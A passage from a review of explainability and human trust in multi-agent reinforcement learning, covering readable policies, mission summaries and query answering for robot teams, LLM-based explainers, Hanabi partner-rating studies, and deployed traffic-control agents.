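A person can read one tree with 16 endings in a few minutes. Four such trees have 65,536 combinations of endings, and seven, one for each signal in Ingolstadt, have about 268 million. The trees alone do not show which combinations will occur, and most may never occur. Joint actions multiply in the same way, which makes it harder for HYDRAVIPER to find the worst one. The Ingolstadt signals have 1,944 joint actions, and dividing the signals into two groups of neighbours cut this to 72 for the larger group without reducing performance. An operator could also read a team's trees in groups if the groups hardly affect each other, but this would not work for robots that have to lift a beam together.

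Trees that work well individually can also fail as a team. In the guarding task, two defenders must cover two targets, and only they know which one an attacker is after. The defenders did fairly well when only one of them used a separately fitted tree. When both did, they succeeded in only 33 per cent of episodes against a range of attackers, compared with 77 per cent for defenders with MAVIPER trees. Milani and colleagues found a likely reason by checking which inputs the trees relied on. Both separately fitted trees mostly used the position of the attacker's target, while each MAVIPER tree concentrated on a different target. Comparing the two separately fitted trees makes the problem easy to spot, though neither looks wrong by itself.

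The same comparison is harder with ELV. Four robots have 64 concepts in total, which form 1,536 pairs of concepts from different robots. The weights on these concepts depend on the shared context, whose 32 numbers have no labels. ELV also scores interactions only in pairs, so it gives no separate score to a plan that needs three robots at once.

Changing a concept and watching the whole team can reveal more than reading the concepts one by one. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses such changes to show whether a team has learned to coordinate, which information about teammates it relies on, and which agents are "lazy", leaving the work to others.

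It is still unknown whether people understand any of these teams better. Neither the work on trees nor *Escaping Local Views* tested this with people. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, calls studies with people the most pressing need in research on concept bottlenecks for reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* criticises user studies for serving one particular audience and lacking shared measures. It proposes measures that need no users, such as how closely a set of logical rules matches an agent's behaviour. However, a set of rules could match that behaviour perfectly and still be too long for an operator to use during a rescue.

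## Summaries and answers for human operators

Decision trees and concept bottlenecks require engineers to build a new team or a readable copy of the old one. An operator who receives a finished team of neural networks needs a description of that team as it is. Engineers can produce one by recording what the robots do in many simulated missions and summarising the recordings, without access to the networks or any change to the robots' behaviour.

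### Charting the likeliest mission

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) explains the policies of centrally controlled teams, in which one joint policy chooses every robot's action from the full state. Its program replaces each recorded situation with an abstract state, a list of yes-or-no facts that the user selects, such as "robot 1 has detected the survivor" or "the fire is out". In an example with three robots and three tasks, this gave 63 abstract states and 577 transitions between them. The program counts how often each transition occurred and uses the frequencies as probabilities.

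The 577 transitions are too many for a person to take in, so the program looks for the most probable route from the start of the mission to its end. It gives each transition with probability $p$ the length $-\log p$, which makes the most probable route the shortest one, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it. The result is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each step at which the team completes a task. In the example, a drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the drone puts out a fire.

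Even the most likely route may be uncommon. The route in the example has seven transitions, and if each had a probability of 80 per cent, the team would follow the whole route in only about one mission in five, although other routes might complete the tasks in the same order. An operator therefore needs to see the route's probability beside the chart.

The program can also use the same abstract states to answer questions. To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", it separates the states in which the rescue happens from those in which it doesn't. It then uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical formulas, to find a short condition that distinguishes the two groups, and a template to turn that condition into a sentence. For a "why not" question, the program compares the state the user asks about with states in which the action happens. For a "what" question,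 it reports what the robots most often do in the states that fit the description.

A simple version of this method can include coincidental conditions in its answers. For example, one answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire. Boggess and colleagues therefore added relevance filters, which limit an answer to the robots and facts that matter for the task. The program answered questions about 19 warehouse robots within four seconds with the filters, but without them it did not finish the larger cases within the one-hour limit.

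The filters rely on knowledge that people supply, such as the rule that a rescue needs both a drone and a ground robot. An answer that the drone needs a partner may therefore be repeating the designer's rule, so it is weak evidence about what the policy has learned.

### Plans that the team never carries out

An operator may also ask why the robots don't do their tasks in a different order, for example "Why don't robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle before robot 2 fights the fire alone?" *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a program that checks whether any route through the abstract states matches the operator's plan. If none does, the program runs extra simulations (ten in the experiments) from the states that came closest to matching. If the plan still doesn't appear, the program gives a reason for the first failure,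 corrects that step and checks the rest. In one case, it answered that the team has to fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot 1 needs robot 3's help to rescue the victim.

Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that a "no" is reliable only if enough simulations have been run. A "yes" can also be wrong, because an abstract state does not record how the robots reached it. Suppose a robot always takes the south stairs after clearing the north room and then the south room, and always takes the north stairs after clearing them in the opposite order. Both kinds of mission pass through the same abstract state, "both rooms clear", so the program can join the start of one to the end of the other. It can then report that the robot can clear north, then south, then take the north stairs, which the robot never does. The published proof that a "yes" is always right shows only that each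 step occurred in some mission, not that any one mission contained them all.

### Robots that act separately

Both methods treat the team as if a single controller had access to everything. But the rescue robots act on their own observations and keep separate logs with no shared clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combines such logs into a Hasse diagram, whose arrows show which tasks came before which others.

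Suppose robot 1's log reads "fire, beam" and robot 2's reads "stairs, beam", because they put out a fire and checked the stairs separately and then lifted the beam together. The program builds the diagram as follows:

1. It reads robot 1's log and draws an arrow from the start to "fire" and another from "fire" to "beam".
2. It reads robot 2's log and draws an arrow from the start to "stairs". The beam is already in the diagram, so the program adds robot 2's name to it and draws an arrow from "stairs" to "beam".
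3. It deletes any arrow that a longer chain of arrows makes unnecessary. There are none in this case.

The diagram shows that both the fire and the stairs came before the beam. No chain of arrows connects the fire to the stairs, so their order is unknown.

The program builds one diagram per mission and uses the whole set to answer questions. If a task has no known order relative to the one in the question, the program marks it as uncertain. It treats uncertain tasks as completed while it searches for conditions, so that it does not overlook a possible requirement. Conditions with a known order become "must" sentences, and uncertain ones become "may" sentences. If every mission produced the diagram above, the answers would look like this:

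| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 lift the beam? | Robot 1 must put out the fire and robot 2 must check the stairs. |
| When does robot 1 put out the fire? | Robot 2 may need to check the stairs. |
| Why don't they lift the beam when only the fire is out? | Robot 2 must check the stairs. |
| What do the robots do after the fire is out? | They lift the beam. Robot 2 may also check the stairs. |

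### What the user studies measured

Boggess and colleagues tested each method with people, who answered questions about simulated rescue robots. Every participant used both the new method and a simpler one.

| Explanation | People | Correct answers | Simpler method | Correct with simpler method | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of the likeliest mission (2022) | 116 | 1.8 of 2 | Animation of the likeliest mission | 0.9 | No significant difference |
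| Filtered answers (2022) | 116 | 5.2 of 6 | Unfiltered answers | 2.3 | Higher |
| Answers about task order (2023) | 88 | 3.1 of 4 | Adapted single-agent method | 0.6 | No significant difference |
| Summaries of separate robots (2026) | 20 | 4.25 of 6 | A graph for each robot, side by side | 3.1 | No significant difference |
| Answers about separate robots (2026) | 21 | Higher for all three types of question | Each robot's answer, merged into one | – | Higher |

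The new methods helped people understand how the robots work together. Separate graphs for each robot make this difficult. They can also mislead people, because each robot's most likely sequence of tasks may not fit the team's most likely plan.

The size of the improvement depends partly on the comparison method. No multi-agent alternatives existed for the 2023 and 2026 studies, so Boggess and colleagues adapted single-agent methods. The adapted method in the 2023 study explained only the first failure in a plan, although some questions required knowing about a later one. For one question in the 2026 study, people had to select every task that could come next, but the adapted method's merged answers never listed uncertain tasks, so people who used them could not have found the full answer on the screen.

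Many questions also began with "Based on the explanation", so they tested whether people understood it. Someone who perfectly understood a false explanation would have received full marks. None of the studies asked people to supervise a team or decide when to intervene.

The two groups in 2026 were small and young, with average ages of 22.6 and 24, because the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists. In the study of summaries, people learned their scores on the questions before they rated the method. If people in the study of answers did too, their higher trust ratings may partly reflect satisfaction with their scores. The robots' reliability did not vary, so a higher rating does not mean that trust was better calibrated.

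Boggess and colleagues suggest that trust did not clearly rise in their 2023 study because the answers mostly listed the conditions a task requires. Such lists help people predict a plan but give them little basis for judging how reliably the robots will carry it out.

### What the recordings leave out

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams for separate robots are correct and complete, but only for a single recorded mission. A diagram is correct if no chain of arrows contradicts the order in a robot's log, and complete if it contains each robot's full sequence. Neither property guarantees what the robots will do on later missions. Like test missions, recordings can miss rare failures and never show conditions that the simulator leaves out.

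A single diagram may also be a poor summary of the missions that the program did record. In the largest rescue test, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 missions produced 100 different diagrams. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but here each one represented only 1 per cent of the missions. They point out that the number of arrows per diagram took only six different values. However, two diagrams with the same number of arrows can show different robots assigned to the fire.

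The sizes are also not directly comparable, because each diagram covers one mission, while the separate graphs together covered all 100. The average diagram in that test had eight nodes, and the separate graphs had 534 in total.

The word "must" can also mislead. Robot 2 may check the stairs before lifting the beam in every recorded mission only because it starts next to them. The program would then report that robot 2 must check the stairs first, even though it might go straight to the beam if rubble blocked the stairs. To find out whether checking the stairs is a real requirement, a tester has to block them in the simulator and run the mission again.

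Answers to "what" questions have a similar problem. Under the published procedure, a task goes on the "will" list, meaning the robots will do it next, if it directly followed the task in question in even one mission. In a warehouse test with 19 tasks, the "will" list had 9 entries and the "may" list had 11. There were only 18 other tasks, so some were probably on both lists.

The method answers "when" questions more cautiously, and its answers sometimes give the operator almost nothing to act on. In the same warehouse, four robots worked so independently that the program found 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. A shared clock would settle the order of tasks within each mission, although the order could still change between missions.

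### Checking an explanation against the policy

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* criticises many existing explanation methods for not assessing the policy quantitatively. It adds that these methods have difficulty when there are several agents, because important events may be far apart.

One way to test an explanation is to check whether it predicts what the agent does. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explained single agents with a diagram of causes. People drew the arrows, for example from the number of barracks to the number of allied units in StarCraft II, and a program learned equations for the strength of each effect. With the simplest type of equation, the model correctly predicted the agent's next action 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 57 per cent of the time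 for a simulated walking robot.

In a test of the explanations, 120 people predicted what the StarCraft agent would do next. Those who received causal explanations scored 10.9 points out of 16, compared with 8.5 for those who received none. Trust did not differ significantly. The prediction test checks people's answers against the agent's behaviour, unlike questions about the explanation itself.

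Good predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful, though. If sounds upstairs always coincide with silence on robot 4's radio, researchers cannot tell from recordings whether robot 2 is responding to the sounds or to the silence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from recordings, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they can establish only by intervening. Here, they could replay the moment without the sound.

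*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) makes such changes systematically. It starts from one situation and searches the neighbouring ones, then reports the connected region in which the agent's action stays the same and the smallest changes to the situation that would alter the action. The search avoids approximation error by querying the policy directly instead of fitting a simpler model to it. The method requires situations made up of discrete values and explains only one action at a time.

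### Tools that let operators investigate

Interactive tools let people choose what to look at. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which lets users query the behaviour of a simulated driving agent. The paper examines whether laypeople can write queries and compares ASQ-IT with fixed summaries in a debugging task.

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) also explains a single agent, but it is closer to the rescue operator's problem because it selects examples of the agent's behaviour to help a person decide when to take over. Early results were promising, but people differed considerably in how they understood the agent's policy.

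Kitware's *MIXTAPE* is designed for teams of agents. It replays missions side by side and splits the reward into parts, so a user can see when the agents favoured reaching an objective over fighting an enemy. It can also represent a policy as a set of states with transitions between them. It groups agents whose networks have similar internal activity, as a sign of coordination, but similar activity could also mean that two agents are reacting to the same thing without coordinating. Kitware describes user studies as part of the project but gives no results from them.

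### Explanations from language models

A language model can answer questions that no template covers, but it can also produce a convincing but wrong explanation. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, try to prevent this by connecting the model to a simulator. In their system, AXIS, the model can add or remove a vehicle, or change what one does, and then receive the new outcome, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the proposed explanation was that a car had changed lanes to avoid another car that was merging. When the simulator stopped the merge, the first car stayed in its lane, which supported the explanation.

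Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles and had another language model judge the explanations. AXIS raised the correctness scores of all five models by between 0.23 and 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge also used the explanations to choose a vehicle's next action from four options. AXIS improved these results for two models and lowered them for three, although most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

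A poor explanation can be worse than none. The judge chose the right action 53 per cent of the time without any explanation, 27 per cent with the unaided explanations from Llama 70B, and 64 per cent with AXIS.

The gain in correctness is probably overstated. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the round whose explanation the judge scored highest for correctness and preference, while the unaided models had only one attempt. They also note that the judge marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, details that people may not want. They plan a study with human participants.

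*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) reports that language models seldom identified the true cause of a robot's decision, even when the prompt contained all the necessary information, although a larger model did better.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, measured this kind of understanding without a human or AI judge. They chose seven small single-agent tasks for which a program can calculate exact answers by examining every possible state. They asked three open-weight language models questions such as which action was best or which of two states was safer. The strongest model scored 85 per cent, the next 70 per cent and the smallest 43 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for random answers.

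Average scores across all the models and random guessing were lowest on questions about whether a group of states contained a dead end and which action was worst. An operator would particularly need correct answers to these questions. In a scheduling task, even the strongest model scored only 59 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for random answers.

Newer or larger models may do better, but even a perfect score would not mean their explanations are faithful, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour in each task and a trained robot may behave differently. For example, a language model could correctly state that the left corridor is safer when robot 2 goes left only because robot 4's radio is quiet.

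## What makes people trust a team of agents

An operator who receives a correct explanation of why robot 2 left a stairwell still has to decide whether to rely on the robot. One person interviewed for *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) distinguished reliance from trust: "I don't know if I give trust, but I do rely on things." Researchers measure both trust and reliance, and the two measures can mislead in different ways.

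### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. After working with an agent, people rate statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing" from 1 to 7. Separate questions can distinguish trust from related attitudes, such as whether a person understands the agent. But people lose nothing by answering carelessly, and a single rating at the end of a mission doesn't show when trust rose or fell.

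Asking people to choose between two partners avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. But the choice shows only a relative preference, and someone who prefers robot 1 to robot 3 may not want either of them near a survivor.

Betting money gives people a reason to judge a robot's reliability carefully. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, people bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. If both bets pay the same, people should back the robot whenever they think it will probably succeed more than half the time. A single bet therefore cannot show whether they expect it to succeed 60 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

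Many experiments record whether people accept an agent's advice. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experiments from 53 papers. In 18 of the experiments, a person accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and made the final decision.

An operator can accept a robot's advice as often as the robot is right and still have poorly calibrated trust. Suppose a robot gives good advice 80 times in 100, and an operator accepts 80 of the 100 recommendations at random. On average, the operator will accept only 64 of the 80 good recommendations, along with 16 of the 20 bad ones. Accepting the 16 bad recommendations is over-reliance, and rejecting the other 16 good ones is under-reliance. To count these errors, a researcher has to know which advice was right.

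Monitoring and takeover are the measures of trust closest to what a rescue operator does. A researcher records which video feed the operator watches and when the operator takes control. These records show how reliance changes from minute to minute, but an operator may stop watching robot 1 either because they trust it or because they are too worried about robot 3 to look away.

### A high-scoring partner that people disliked

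Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two partners. One was SmartBot, which follows programmer-written rules. The other had learned by Other-Play, which shuffles arbitrary labels during training to discourage private conventions. Participants did not know which partner was which.

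The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions that compared the partners directly, including which one they trusted more. The eighth question, about mental workload, showed no clear preference. Some people found the learned agent undemanding only because they had given up working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

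Three participants scored 24 out of 25 points in a game with the learned agent. Over three games, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with that agent, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

Novices rated the two agents about equally, while experienced players rated the learned agent much lower than the other. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which helps little when they cannot predict their partner. This matters for rescue robots because their first operators are also likely to be experts.

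### Eight agents and 241 people

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will rate it. Each of 241 people played eight games of Hanabi, four with one agent and four with another. The first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a good partner.

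After each set, people rated six statements about teamwork, mutual understanding, trust, predictability and the team's prospects. The researchers added the scores into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Only one of the six statements is about trust, so the results reflect people's general opinion of a partner more than their trust in it.

Each pair of agents also played 125 games together. The table gives their average scores out of 25. Any-Play is a training method that rewards varied play. Each level of off-belief learning assumes that the partner plays like the level below.

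| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| SmartBot (rules) | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| HolmesBot (rules) | 20.7 | – | 6.2 |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

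Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people can like a learned partner better than a rule-based one. Other-Play and Any-Play did best with agents trained by other methods, but people rated them poorly and scored fewer points with them than with the off-belief agents. Anyone who used those cross-play results to choose a partner for people would have picked the wrong agent here.

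SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings in the 2025 study, whereas SmartBot had been the clear favourite in 2021. Siu and colleagues nevertheless present the two results as agreeing. The difference may come from the participants' experience, since novices had never minded Other-Play much. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants rated their own experience above 5 out of 7. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more.

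### What predicted the ratings

The next table gives the correlation between each measure and the teamwork rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Siu and colleagues calculated most of the correlations twice because RandomBot differs so much from the other agents. An asterisk marks correlations that were not statistically significant.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
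|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Variety of actions | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Variety of responses to the partner's actions | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Consistency of a move's meaning across situations | −0.03* | −0.22 |
| Dependence of each move on the one before | 0.52 | 0.33 |
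| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Variety of actions is the entropy of the agent's choices,

$$H=-\sum_{x}p(x)\ln p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the agent takes action $x$. Hanabi has 20 possible actions, so $H$ is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and 3.0 for one that uses all 20 equally. RandomBot scored 2.9 and the other agents between 2.6 and 2.8. People liked variety among the sensible agents, but they did not like random play.

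Siu and colleagues conclude that the variety of an agent's actions, how rarely it makes plainly bad moves, and how well it plays with other AI agents predict the rating better than the score a person achieves with it. The evidence is mixed. Variety of actions predicts the rating better than the score only when RandomBot is excluded, and discarding playable cards is clearly a better predictor than the score only when RandomBot is included. The correlation for cross-play with the same method excludes all the rule-based agents, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

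Only two measures, the variety of an agent's responses and the dependence of each move on the previous one, beat the score in both columns. For the second, the researchers fitted a curve, which can follow the data more closely than a straight line. Agents with a middling value on this measure received the best ratings, perhaps because too much attention to the last move leaves too little for longer plans.

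The sample also makes the correlations less reliable. The 241 people gave 482 ratings, but each agent has only one average value for each property, so each correlation compares the ratings with just seven or eight different values. One unusual agent can therefore completely change a correlation, as RandomBot does for variety of actions. The score with a human partner, by contrast, varies with the luck of the cards, which weakens its correlation with any other measure.

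The finding about bad moves has better support. During play, people could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43 per cent followed a card that the agent had enough information to know was unplayable. Of those made after a discard, 13 per cent followed the discard of a card that the agent could have known was playable. Such moves made up about 1 per cent of turns or less in games between the trained agents, so people noticed them far out of proportion to their number.

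The size of the effect is less certain. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding playable cards in one more turn out of every hundred lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points. But no agent except RandomBot did this in more than 0.5% of turns, so the estimate extends beyond the data. Among the other agents, the predicted difference is at most about 4.5 points.

A good move can also look like a mistake. For example, robot 2 may leave a stairwell in the middle of a search because robot 4 is better placed to finish it. Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid moves that look irrational or explaining such moves to people in advance. Training agents to avoid them could make a team easier to trust but worse at its job.

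### Newer ratings of learned partners

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires and tests them with 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about a partner's behaviour, such as whether it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items, divided among the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own.

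In one study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Rating | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
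| The person's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, so its low ratings are evidence of a risk in training with a single partner and can't be generalized to all reinforcement learning. Participants also found out whether each partner was human before rating it, which may explain some of the human partner's small lead.

People gave themselves almost the same rating no matter who they played with. An operator who does the same will tend to blame the robots when a mission goes badly, even when the operator's own instructions caused the failure.

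The other two studies involved 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot and 133 drivers who used Tesla's trip planner. In both, people who rated a system as more cooperative also tended to rate it as more trustworthy, with an average correlation of 0.66. Attig and colleagues have yet to link the scales to performance or to how often people follow or override an AI's suggestions.

People seem to trust an agent more when it adapts to them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that sorts partners' behaviour into types. As it plays, it keeps checking which type best predicts its partner's next action and adjusts if the partner changes strategy. In a trial, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds of a harder version of Overcooked, with a different agent in each round. Teams with the adaptive agent scored highest, and people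 trusted it more than an agent that had practised with a varied population but did not adapt in this way. Judging by the published statistics, the comparison of trust covered only about 64 people, because the researchers excluded those who were inactive or failed attention checks.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, measured how much people trusted a real robot arm. A person and the robot built a block structure together, and each had only a picture of how it should look from their own side. Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot in random order and filled in a standard trust questionnaire before the experiment and after each version.

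Average trust among the five participants was 68.6 at the start. It fell to 57.1 after they worked with a reinforcement-learning policy, and four of them stopped that task early out of frustration. Average trust was 81.1 after they worked with a version that planned with a language model, and 84.9 when the robot also estimated the person's goal. The language-model versions could also hold a conversation, which may have raised trust regardless of how well they planned. With only five participants, the small difference between those two versions is little evidence that estimating the person's goal raised trust.

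### Whether trust matches reliability

A trust score of 57.1 can only be judged against what the robot can do. In this pilot the drop in trust seems justified, as only one person finished the structure with the reinforcement-learning policy. In simulation, however, two copies of that approach paired with each other had finished all ten structures, while a reinforcement-learning agent paired with a language-model planner finished none. An operator who knew only that the two copies had succeeded would have had good reason to trust the robot, but that trust would have been misplaced.

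The Hanabi results suggest that people's opinions of an agent are only weakly related to its performance. A correlation of 0.35 means that differences in score account for about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 4 per cent when RandomBot is excluded. In the 2021 study, ratings of how well the agent was playing had no significant correlation with the score. Some of this weakness is reasonable, because the score also depends on the cards and on the person's own play. The three players who did far better with the partner they liked less are clearer evidence of a mismatch between opinion and performance.

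These games cannot show over-reliance in the ordinary sense. A Hanabi player cannot take over the partner's turn, so the player has to rely on the partner with or without trust. A player can stop giving hints to a partner that ignores them, but that is a form of under-reliance.

Trust also has to change as reliability changes. Violette and colleagues found that people became more willing to back a robot again when they saw it succeed after a failure. A success had the same effect whether or not a failure came right before it. Participants watched videos of one robot and did not supervise it. Whether this recovery of trust is justified depends on what went wrong. If a gripper slipped by chance, several later successes are good evidence that the robot works. But ten successes in bright corridors are no evidence that robot 3 will work in a dark one if its cracked camera fails only in dim light.

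Explanations can make people follow an agent's advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose the robot makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them good. Without explanations, an operator accepts 70 of the good recommendations and 8 of the bad ones. Counting the 12 bad recommendations rejected, the operator makes the right choice 82 times. With explanations that sound convincing whether or not the advice is good, the operator accepts 78 of the good recommendations and 18 of the bad ones. Acceptance rises from 78 to 96, but the number of right choices falls to 80. Researchers who relied on a trust questionnaire would probably conclude that the explanations had helped.

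Similarly, when Gyevnár and colleagues used a language model to judge driving explanations, poor explanations made its predictions worse than no explanation at all. The partner studies described here were not designed to test whether people respond the same way. Their agents differed in skill and style at the same time, and in the pilot also in whether they could talk. A proper test would combine both reliable and unreliable robots with both faithful and misleading explanations, then count how often people accepted bad advice in each case.

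A robot that turns down a task it cannot do gives the operator useful information about its limits, but it may still lose some trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) argues that people may hold a robot more responsible for refusing to help than for making a mistake. It also cites evidence that delegation depends on a robot's apparent ability and intentions as well as people's overall trust in it. An honest refusal could therefore lower a person's rating of the robot and still lead to better decisions about when to use it.

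### When one robot in a team fails

The trust ratings and bets described so far come from people who worked with, or watched, one agent at a time, which is the usual arrangement. Of the 53 papers that Hughes and Habli reviewed, 34 paired one person with one AI, and none combined several people with several AIs. Their search covered only papers that use the phrase "human-AI team", so it missed much of the work on robots and drones.

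An operator supervising four robots has to decide how much a failure by one should lower their trust in the others. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) describes earlier findings, from simple tasks such as reading gauges, that people tend to trust or distrust a system as a whole instead of judging each part. If the four robots were a rescue team and robot 3 had a cracked camera, an operator who judged them this way would interrupt the good robots too often and leave robot 3 alone too long.

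Experienced fighter pilots seem to judge each drone in a team separately. In a cockpit simulator, pilots flew attack missions with four drones. On some missions, one drone fell behind the formation before correcting itself, and the pilots later chose which drone would attack a ground target. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The fault was mild, though, and people with less training may not judge the drones separately as well.

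The interviews in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* also suggest that people can shift their reliance from one robot to another. When communication failed, the most common first reaction was to call the other robot. But people lost trust quickly if they could not tell what was happening, and they disagreed about whether trust could recover. Some would trust a robot again once it answered their calls. One would return only to "half trust", because the robot had shown it could suddenly cut out.

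Judging each robot separately is not always right either, because robots that learned together can share a fault. Suppose robot 3 mistakes a shadow for a hole. The other robots might make the same mistake 2% of the time if the cause is robot 3's cracked lens, but 50% of the time if it is the neural network that all four share. An operator who considers the two causes equally likely should expect each of the other robots to make the mistake 26% of the time. Blaming only the robot that failed, as the pilots did with their drones, would lead the operator to trust the others too much. Showing the same shadow to a robot with an intact camera would help the operator decide whether to withdraw one robot or all four.

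## Safeguards and proof required in real deployments

On 8 March 2024, 67 learned agents began setting the speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, with one agent for each overhead gantry of electronic signs. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent ... Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. The agents made about 35 million decisions in their first six months and were still setting the limits a year after the launch.

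The learned part only sets speed limits. Every 30 seconds, each agent picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour for all lanes, based on the speed and density of traffic at its own sensor and at the next agent's sensor upstream, and on the limit planned for the next sign downstream. The agents share one network, which the researchers trained with MAPPO on eight simulated signs. Each agent has its own reward, part of which encourages neighbouring signs to slow traffic in smooth steps, so the agents learn to coordinate.

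### Traffic lights and a hundred cars

Reinforcement learning has also controlled real traffic lights. Traffic Technology Today reported in 2020 that a system from Vivacity Labs had gone live in Greater Manchester and then run three neighbouring junctions at once. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the developers describe training the system in a simulation calibrated with past sensor data, then using it to control five junctions simultaneously. These accounts contradict *GuideLight* (2024), which states that nobody had yet deployed reinforcement learning on real signals. VivaCity advertises a 23 per cent cut in journey time, but that figure comes from a single junction and so is not evidence of good coordination between junctions.

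*GuideLight* addresses what a city would let an agent control. Most research agents can give a green light to any set of traffic movements in any order, but real signals often repeat a fixed order that drivers can predict. An agent that has to keep to a fixed order controls only how long each green light lasts.

Much of the research is still limited to simulations with real traffic data. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3 per cent less delay than fixed timing, but only 34.4 per cent less than actuated signals, which respond to detected vehicles. It covers one junction and leaves coordination between junctions to future work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises the frequent use of fixed timing as a baseline, because actuated signals are the usual standard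 in practice. Cities that already have actuated signals can therefore expect smaller gains than many papers report.

Beijing Daily's report on "AI traffic police" (2026) describes five cooperating agents that have set the signals at up to 62 junctions since June 2026, and says that stops along main roads fell by 25.2 per cent. The report does not mention reinforcement learning, and the word "agent" in a news story does not show that a system learned by trial and error.

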